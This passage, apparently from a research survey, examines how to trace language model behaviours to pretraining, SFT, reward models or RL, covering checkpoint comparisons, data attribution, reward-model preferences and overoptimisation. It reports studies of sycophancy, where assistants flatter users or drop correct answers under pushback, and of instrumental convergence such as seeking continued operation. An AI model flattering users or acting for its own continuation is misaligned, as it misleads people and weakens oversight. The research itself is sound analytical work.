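The obvious test of claim 2 is to measure the behaviour before and after each stage. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this for three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and for Llama-7B, all small and old by current standards. They took about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers. From that checkpoint they ran PPO and DPO separately. The table shows changes relative to the base model, averaged over the four models and the two methods.

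| Aspect | Measure | Overall change | Stage with most of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a prompt | Negligible | Slight rise at SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Recognition of 983 wrong actions as wrong | Improved 31% | Gains at both stages |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | Down 25% | SFT |
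| Privacy | Leaks of details that the user has just called private | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |

Li and colleagues use "RLHF" for the whole procedure, including SFT, and by that definition RLHF more than doubled stereotypical bias. But most of the increase came before any training against a reward, apparently from imitating the preferred answers during SFT. They suggest that the models learned to agree with users from the helpfulness data. This seems plausible, because the test measures whether the model agrees with biased statements, and a model that agreed with everything would get the worst possible score.

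Their explanation for toxicity is that two training stages can push the model in opposite directions on the same data. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, 5.7% of which were highly toxic. Of the rejected answers, 8.6% were highly toxic, so training on the contrast between the two should reduce toxicity. However, the measured changes were mostly within the margin of error, so there is little effect to explain.

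Comparing a model before and after a training stage measures the combined effect of the stage's objective, prompts, data and extra training steps. The result can also depend on the order of the stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Few failures remained for RLVR to fix, so the small drop at that stage doesn't show that RLVR is useless for recall. The paper calls these comparisons observational for reasons like this, and doesn't credit any single training objective with the change.

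The choice of checkpoint can reverse the conclusion about RL's effect. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 76 items about instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation. The model showed the behaviour on 25% of items after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of RLVR. At the final RLVR checkpoint, 13 of the items that had shown the behaviour after SFT no longer did and 3 others had started to, leaving 9 of the 76, or about 12%. Most of the rise between SFT and step 200 happened during DPO, and by the end of RLVR the rate had fallen below its SFT level. Comparing only SFT with step 200 would miss both facts and suggest that RL nearly doubled the behaviour.

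### Changing one ingredient

Testing claim 3 requires two RL runs with the same starting checkpoint, prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but different rewards. One run might use a reward model fitted to all of the raters' comparisons, and the other a reward model fitted to the same comparisons minus those in which raters preferred the flattering response. If the first run produces more flattery, the removed comparisons are responsible. The second run is essential because training can change a model's scores even when the rewards are random.

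Differences in reward scale can confound such comparisons. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling $\beta$, so two reward models that score on different scales also differ in optimisation pressure. The result also applies only to the checkpoint that both runs started from. If that checkpoint almost never flatters anyone, there is very little flattery for either reward to reinforce.

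Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so it can show what the same reward model does without any weight updates. A researcher can apply it to the pre-RL checkpoint and count how often the selected answers flatter the user. For a fair comparison, $n$ should be chosen so that best-of-n and RL have the same KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for four draws. Matching a policy that RL moved by 6 nats would take about 1,100 draws for every prompt.

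This test, like reweighting samples from the starting policy, shows whether that policy and the reward model are enough to explain the flattery. It can't show whether the raters preferred flattery or the reward model predicted their preferences wrongly. If the RL-trained model flatters far more at the same divergence, likely reasons include rewards on other prompts that also changed its responses to this one, and a fault in the algorithm.

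Another test is to fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on high-scoring answers, without RL. If the copy flatters just as much, claim 4 fails, at least when the alternative to RL is this kind of fine-tuning. It is safer to draw the answers from the starting model, because answers from the RL-trained policy carry the effects of RL, as the samples from R1-Zero did when DeepSeek fine-tuned on them.

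Yang Liu and colleagues ran a thorough version of this test. They built sets of survey answers in which from 0% to 100% reflected one group's majority view, and trained three base models on them in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. On the questions covered in training, all five exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the answers reflected the majority view of Democrats, the model gave that view more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, and stronger after SFT alone or when DPO came last. It would therefore have been a mistake to blame RL for a GRPO-trained model's lean towards the majority, because SFT on the same mixture produced a bigger lean.

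The amount of training also has to match. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared how far SFT and RLVR shift a model's language in 30 runs, with five random seeds for each method on each of three base models. SFT gave better validation scores for Llama and Gemma, and RLVR did for Qwen. The researchers therefore also compared the weaker run with the checkpoint from the better run that had the closest score. Without this second comparison, a difference in language might only have reflected how well each model had learned the task.

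It also helps to measure the behaviour on prompts where it never earned a reward, since a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others through the shared weights. In the survey experiment, the models' leanings spread to questions outside the training data, though the effect was smaller there and levelled off once one group's share of the answers passed about 70%. Wide spread alone doesn't show that RL was the cause, since a new system prompt could also make a model more agreeable everywhere. The measurement therefore needs a checkpoint from before RL and a reliable list of the prompts used in training.

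### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution tries to find the training examples that made a model behave as it does. Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The two gradients show how each example would change the weights, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If both examples push the weights in similar directions, giving $z$ more weight in training lowers the loss on $z'$ and the value is negative. Li and colleagues used pairs of a model's outputs from before and after a training step as test examples, so influential training data are those that push the model towards its later outputs. The researchers flipped the sign and scaled each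 score to between −1 and 1, so that a high score means a large contribution to the observed change.

Inverting the Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is not feasible, so Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf and compressed the change in each layer's weights to a low-rank matrix. They computed the gradients from the imitation loss for SFT and from the preference loss for DPO. In PPO, the policy trains on its own rollouts rather than on the raters' comparisons, so they computed the influence on the reward model instead. The PPO scores therefore indicate which comparisons led the reward model to favour the newer outputs, but do not account for the optimiser, the PPO prompts or the starting policy.

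The average scores broadly followed the benchmark changes, which Li and colleagues treat as a cross-check. Some averages were low because a few examples had most of the influence. For truthfulness, the mean score for the SFT of Pythia 6.9B was only 0.021. They chose the method to avoid retraining, so the scores only predict the effect of removing an example. Their theoretical justification for the approximation is also weak, because it relies on the losses being convex, and they are not convex in a neural network's weights.

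Shicheng Liu, Siyuan Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, also acted on the examples they found. In one case, a user wanted to look professional for a job interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested leggings and a cropped sweater. The method traced this partly to a comparison in which someone had asked for casual trousers and the preferred answer recommended leggings. That answer suited the casual request, but it contributed to the model's poor advice about interviews.

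The method represents each comparison by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the preferred answer and for the rejected one. It projects the features of the bad answer onto the set of all weighted averages of these differences. Then it adds comparisons, nearest first, until some weighted average of the selected ones equals that projection. To correct the behaviour, it reverses the reward model's training on those comparisons and fine-tunes the policy on the prompts it had answered badly, with a KL penalty to limit changes to its answers to other prompts.

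Shicheng Liu and colleagues tried this on models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, trained for dialogue or summarisation. Between 24% and 29% of the answers to 500 validation prompts counted as bad, and the method traced them to roughly 2% of the comparisons. On those prompts, a reward model and GPT-4 preferred the corrected model's answer to the original's 69–81% of the time.

The paper presents these win rates as evidence that the explanations are correct, but the correction also gave the policy extra training on the same prompts. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the win rates on those prompts rose to 83–92%, but the corrected models did worse than the originals on the full set of validation prompts in nearly every comparison. The tracing method hadn't changed, so the win rate evidently depends on much more than the quality of the explanation. A more informative control would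 reverse the training on an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons.

More fundamentally, the method wrongly assumes that any answer the policy gives must have a high reward. An answer with a middling reward can still be common if the starting policy already favoured it. If the leggings had come from SFT, the method would still have searched the preference data for an explanation and found the nearest match.

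Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched the SFT data instead. They examined the finished Tülu 3, after its RL stage, and looked for features of prompts that triggered the wrong behaviour. For instance, if the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal language with code. They report that many such correlations survive the later stages, and they ran experiments with altered training data to check for causation. This method can show that SFT is one cause of a habit, but RL may also have strengthened it.

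### Base models and patterns of error

Reproducing a behaviour in the base model shows that RL didn't create it, but shows little about how much RL contributed. RL can make a rare behaviour common, so the behaviour's rate in the base model matters more than a single example. That rate is hard to measure because a base model may need several worked examples in its prompt before it answers questions at all, and those examples influence its answers. Some base models were also trained on instruction data, as Olmo 3's base model was during midtraining.

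Researchers can also ask which errors each objective should produce. McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains the strengths and weaknesses of language models by the problem they were trained to solve, meaning the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. One of its examples is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The decoding rule works equally well on any message, but a system trained to predict text should do better when the decoded message is a likely sentence, because it guesses likely words when it is unsure.

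RL that uses a program to check answers gives the same reward for decoding a likely sentence as an unlikely one, so it should weaken the tendency to make more mistakes on unlikely sentences. If a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 still makes more mistakes on them, that suggests the extra mistakes come from pretraining. If the gap disappears, RL may be the reason, but a larger model that makes few mistakes of any kind would also show little gap. RL could also preserve the gap if its training problems contain mostly likely sentences.

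### The mode-collapse mistake

A well-known attempt to explain the habits of OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002 by RLHF was wrong because OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described these habits and compared the model with davinci, an OpenAI base model. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci spread its answers fairly evenly. When janus altered an answer partway through, the text often returned to its original ending.

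The post's original title added "due to RLHF". There was a good theoretical reason to suspect RLHF, since next-token prediction penalises unjustified confidence, while RL concentrates probability on whatever scores well. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recounts discussing the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. OpenAI's index of its models soon confirmed the correction. It lists text-davinci-002 as a product of FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. The model OpenAI trained with PPO was text-davinci-003.

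Even this doesn't fully rule out RL. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with few or none from base models. If one of those models was trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up its behaviour from those outputs. The *Mysteries of mode collapse* correction also maintains that RLHF can cause mode collapse, and the post gives an example from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. An OpenAI model trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment turned every story into a wedding party.

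A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003. That model did not show the preference for 97, and across four prompts the base model did not consistently give the most varied answers. Readers pointed out that the post had first used davinci as the base model, although text-davinci-002 and 003 came from code-davinci-002. One commenter disputed the conclusion, having found text-davinci-003 far harder than 002 to steer away from writing the same kind of sentimental poem. The commenter argued that measuring variety from one token to the next could miss this, because stories can differ in every sentence and still all end at a wedding.

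Li and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence on narrowing because they trained the models themselves. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model is confident about each next token, on the models' own outputs. In Llama-7B it fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT and then to 5.72 after PPO. In Pythia 1.4B it fell from 7.10 to 6.32 after SFT and only to 6.25 after PPO. Both stages narrowed the output, but the share due to each differed between the models. The original post had established only claim 1, that text-davinci-002 gave narrower answers than davinci, and text-davinci-002 was not trained from davinci.

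### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

The percentage of a behaviour due to RL can depend on whether we measure what RL does alone or what changes when it is left out. Suppose a base model flatters 1% of the time, and SFT and RL each multiply the odds of flattery by ten. Either stage alone would raise the rate to about 9%, and the two together would raise it to 50%. Leaving out RL would remove 41 points of the 49-point increase, or 83%. Leaving out SFT would remove the same amount, so the two shares add up to 167%. If we instead credit each stage with what it achieves alone, each gets about 8 points, and together they account for 33% of the increase.

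In this example, each stage accounts for a separate factor of ten in the odds, but real training stages change each other's effects. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ran the same RLVR stage on models that had been through SFT and on models that had been through on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a teacher model guides a student on the student's own answers. After 260 steps, the distilled models reached 38.5–43.1% accuracy, compared with 33.4–36.8% for the SFT models. Models from the two groups could start with similar variety in their outputs and still gain very different amounts from RLVR.

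The order of training methods also matters. In the survey experiment, GRPO after DPO gave the weakest exaggeration of any route, while DPO after GRPO left it strong. Yang Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that most of its samples agree, which gives GRPO little difference in reward to learn from. They also further trained models that already leaned towards one party on a balanced set of answers. A second round of SFT removed the lean, but DPO left the models close to where they had started. For some starting models, no mixture of answers restored the balance on routes that included GRPO.

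### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can test claim 1 and little else on a closed model. They can compare released versions and look for patterns of error. They can also change the system prompt if the company offers access to the model without adding its own.

Murray and colleagues also built a search tool that needs only a model's replies. One language model writes prompts that combine various features, another scores the tested model's replies for a particular failure, and the search concentrates on features that led to high scores. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 could reply that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Of the 75 prompts that the search returned for each model, 52% drew an unwarranted contradiction from Haiku 4.5 and 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search selects for failures, these rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary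 use. Murray and colleagues also could not observe which features of a prompt had triggered a failure in the closed models. They traced causes only in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, and the same explanation may not hold for Claude.

The other tests require checkpoints from before and after RL, the reward model, the training data or the base model, and companies rarely release these. Anyone can pay to use OpenAI's base model *davinci-002*, but it can't substitute for the base model of a current chatbot, because OpenAI offers it as a replacement for its old GPT-3 base models and its training data ends in September 2021.

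Models can also give similar answers after different training. Yang Liu and colleagues tested an intervention meant to override a political preference on two-stage models that ended up leaning Republican. It changed 2% of answers in models that had leaned Republican since the first stage and 10% in those that had started out neutral. To learn about the training itself, outsiders therefore depend on what developers disclose, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. Months of outside prompting had suggested the wrong training method for text-davinci-002, and the correct answer came from people who knew how OpenAI had trained it.

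## What do reward models reward, and where do their preferences come from?

Suppose a controlled experiment shows that a travel chatbot stopped suggesting eco-friendly hotels because of its reward model. The developer then knows which part of training to look at, but not why the reward model scored such suggestions low. A reward model is a language model fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so its preferences can have several sources. The raters may have disliked the suggestions. The pairs of answers they saw may have included eco-friendly options only where they were out of place. Or the low score may come from the underlying language model's pretraining, even if no rater expressed a view on such suggestions.

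### Which preferences a dataset can measure

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a dataset's measurable and expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways the two answers in a pair differ. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer the rater picks. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of life, the raters' choices cannot show whether they prefer secular or traditional values.

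To find the differences without guessing them in advance, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features, here about four out of 32 for each pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words after looking at pairs where it was strongly active. A second model labelled other pairs using only the description, and the researchers dropped features whose values did not match the labels. Finally, they estimated each feature's effect with a logistic regression:

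$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + b_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, included because raters often favour longer answers.

They applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models with very random sampling, and the answers in a pair tended to differ in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. PRISM therefore provides plenty of evidence about refusals but much less about content, regardless of what its raters prefer.

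### What raters chose

The table gives some of the expressed preferences. Each number is the change in the predicted chance that raters choose an answer when the answer has the feature, with length held equal.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
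| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preference datasets conflict on refusals. Raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, while visitors to LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so how a reward model scores refusals may depend on the proportions.

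Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. This may explain the Community Alignment raters' choices better than a dislike of environmentalism, since three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model fitted to these choices could still learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when users ask about it. The hotel chatbot's habit could arise this way even if every rater cared about the climate.

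An average can also hide disagreement among raters. Community Alignment raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

These features explain a good part of the raters' choices. They predicted choices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. These are correlations, so raters may have reacted to something else that tends to accompany a feature.

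One experiment tested for causation. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of the reward model test RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other subjects, so the votes on refusals affect what the reward model learns about safety. But the rise overstates how much the original votes lowered the score, because reversing a vote against refusal also adds a vote for it. Deleting the 1,000 pairs would have been a cleaner test of their effect.

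*Inverse Constitutional AI* compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as this one did. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the sparse features into the reward model, so researchers can inspect the features behind a score. Inspecting the model is useful because a reward model can have preferences that were never in its comparison data.

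### What the base model contributes

An earlier study found that two reward models, trained by one developer on the same preference data, favoured different answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama.

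The study used a word list from psychology that separates agency (success, freedom, ability) from communion (love, friends, family), and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized. Both groups favoured communion words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among their ten top-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

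The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves gave to these words, both after pretraining alone and after instruction tuning. To compare the language models more broadly, Christian and colleagues used DPO's expression for the reward, treating the log ratio of two models' probabilities, $\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$, as the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

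In practice, words that neither model would ever use dominate this raw ratio. If a junk token falls from a probability of one in a billion to one in a trillion, while "Love" falls from 60% to 10%, the log ratio is −6.9 for the junk token and only −1.8 for "Love". Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which brings the junk token's score to practically zero and that of "Love" to about −0.6. With this correction, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons from a Gemma 2 model to a Llama 3 model, with model sizes ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

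The ten public reward models differed in more than their base model. For instance, three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained two of their own with identical data and settings, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. When they used about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Scores for individual words moved closer together, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

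More comparisons reduced the gap further, and with about 100,000 it largely disappeared. That number may not apply to other models. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons, and an existing pair of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. However, that pair's training method is designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the model's leanings.

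One-word answers are an unusual test, and Movva and colleagues question how far such results extend to ordinary prompts. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work that found similar patterns in longer high-scoring answers. They measured reward models, and inferred from the top-scoring words that the bias also reaches chatbots.

If the inference holds, RL and pretraining are harder to separate as explanations. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same language model, so a leaning from pretraining enters the ideal policy twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. Suppose RL makes a chatbot talk more about love. Comparing checkpoints would correctly trace the increase to the RL stage, and comparing rewards would correctly trace it to the reward model, but neither would show that the preference came from pretraining text. To find that out,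 a researcher would have to build reward models from different language models, fit them to the same preference data, and train the same starting policy with each.

### Could raters' working conditions matter?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' preferences may change as they work, whereas the sources so far treat them as fixed. They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation during annotation. They hypothesise that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off giving advice.

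Suppose raters usually prefer such an answer with probability $p_0$, but make a fraction $f$ of their judgements in a shifted state that changes this probability by $\delta$. Their overall preference rate is then $p_0 + f\delta$. If a fifth of the judgements shift by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this rate exactly widens the reward gap by $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$, and the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12\beta}$. If the two answers would otherwise have been equally likely, the probability of the favoured one rises to 56% at $\beta = 2$ and to 77% at $\beta = 10$.

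Hiring more raters would average out individual good and bad days, but not a shift that pushes most raters the same way. Shared conditions also make that shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200 that share conditions, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative, and the paper presents no preference data in which such a shift occurs. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers.

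They propose a way to test for the effect. If the effect exists, raters' preferences should drift within a working session as distressing prompts accumulate, even after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Stable preferences would count against it. The test needs records of who judged what and when, which companies seldom release. The proposed pilot study would instead measure emotional style in three public checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, using 200 prompts. It could show that the measures work, but not that tired raters caused the style, because GPT-4o provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tülu 3's DPO stage. Rater state is worth checking, but for now it is a poor explanation for any particular chatbot's behaviour.

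### Overoptimisation

A reward model can agree well with its raters on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide for a policy optimised hard against it. As optimisation continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured it systematically. Human judgements on that scale would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting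 policy. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The constant $a$ mostly sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how soon the improvement wears off. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b = 2.5$. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws per prompt. The formulas came from trying out different shapes on the data, but the best-of-n version also passed a real test. The researchers settled on it with results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

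Using larger proxies and training them on more comparisons made the downturn milder, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. This weakens the previous section's test, which matches the two methods by divergence, because a best-of-n policy and an RL policy at 6 nats may have undergone quite different amounts of optimisation. Matching by proxy score brought the two methods much closer together in these experiments, so a careful comparison would report results matched both ways.

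Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gain is disappointing but never turns into a loss. (The heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied can wipe it out altogether.) Gao and colleagues instead expect that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

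The gold model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the fall in this experiment cannot come from a change in the raters' tastes. For the same reason, the experiment does not measure the gap between what human raters choose and what people want.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to DPO-style methods, which train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the evidence is stronger for a downturn than for this exact curve.

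*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Its theory treats answer qualities as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can also gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The lower limit applies, so once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm.

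The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when the labels contained realistic noise, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Increasing the data 500-fold over that range raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The study selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so it does not show whether full RL training follows the same law.

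### From a reward model's preference to a chatbot's habit

If an audit shows that a reward model strongly favours some kind of answer, whether RL makes the chatbot give more such answers also depends on how often the policy already gives them. A reward model may give "Love" the top score of all one-word answers, but a chatbot that always replies in paragraphs will never receive that reward. Frequencies in the preference data are a poor guide to how often the policy gives an answer. About 16% of the LMArena pairs involve a refusal, but other chatbots wrote those answers, and the policy in training may refuse far more or far less often. An audit is much more useful for prediction when it also reports how often the policy gives the kind of answer it examines.

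Conversely, RL can produce a habit that the audit never detected. Pan and colleagues point out that during training a policy produces text increasingly unlike what the reward model was fitted to, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The answers that matter most may also be too rare to appear in an audit done before training. At the peak of the invented best-of-n curve, the selected answer is typically the highest-scoring of about 1,400. An audit of 500 answers to the same prompt from the starting policy would have only a 30% chance of including one that scores in the top 1/1,400 of the distribution. Repeating the audit on answers sampled during RL would show which ones the reward is reinforcing.

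## Does training on human feedback make models sycophantic?

Sycophancy means putting agreement with the user, or flattery, ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. It is probably the behaviour that people most often blame on human feedback. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation against the reward model makes agreement common.

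Researchers use the word for several behaviours. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for four of them:

- The assistants gave more positive comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They often gave up correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
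- They adopted wrong answers that the user had suggested only tentatively. This lowered the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 by up to 27%.
- They repeated users' mistakes. For instance, they analysed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's because the user had called it hers, although they could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the survey had no comparison group. It also did not establish how people experience such answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five definitions of sycophancy in use and notes that current research doesn't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

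Even answers that look alike may come from different processes inside a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, whereas a linear boundary separated the model's internal representations perfectly from layer 14 onwards. (Perfect separation is easier than it sounds. A layer typically has thousands of dimensions, so a linear boundary can fit even arbitrary labels on 948 points, and the result means much more if it holds for situations left out of the fit.)

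### Sycophancy without RLHF

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research. Later papers describe the results differently. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026), large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang et al., 2023) reports that RLHF did not reduce the agreement and sometimes increased it. On either account, much of the agreement was present without RLHF.

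OpenAI's base models, by contrast, agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance on the language-research questions. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned without RLHF, was one of the OpenAI models that did clearly agree. The two companies' starting points may not have been comparable, because Anthropic's model with "zero steps" of RLHF may already have learned to imitate example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant.

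Wei and colleagues used the same three subjects to test Google's PaLM models, with 1,000 questions on each. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which here meant supervised training on tasks phrased as instructions, raised agreement by 26.0% on average in the smallest model. None of these increases involved a reward model. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion, and that instruction data may not teach a model to tell an opinion from an instruction.

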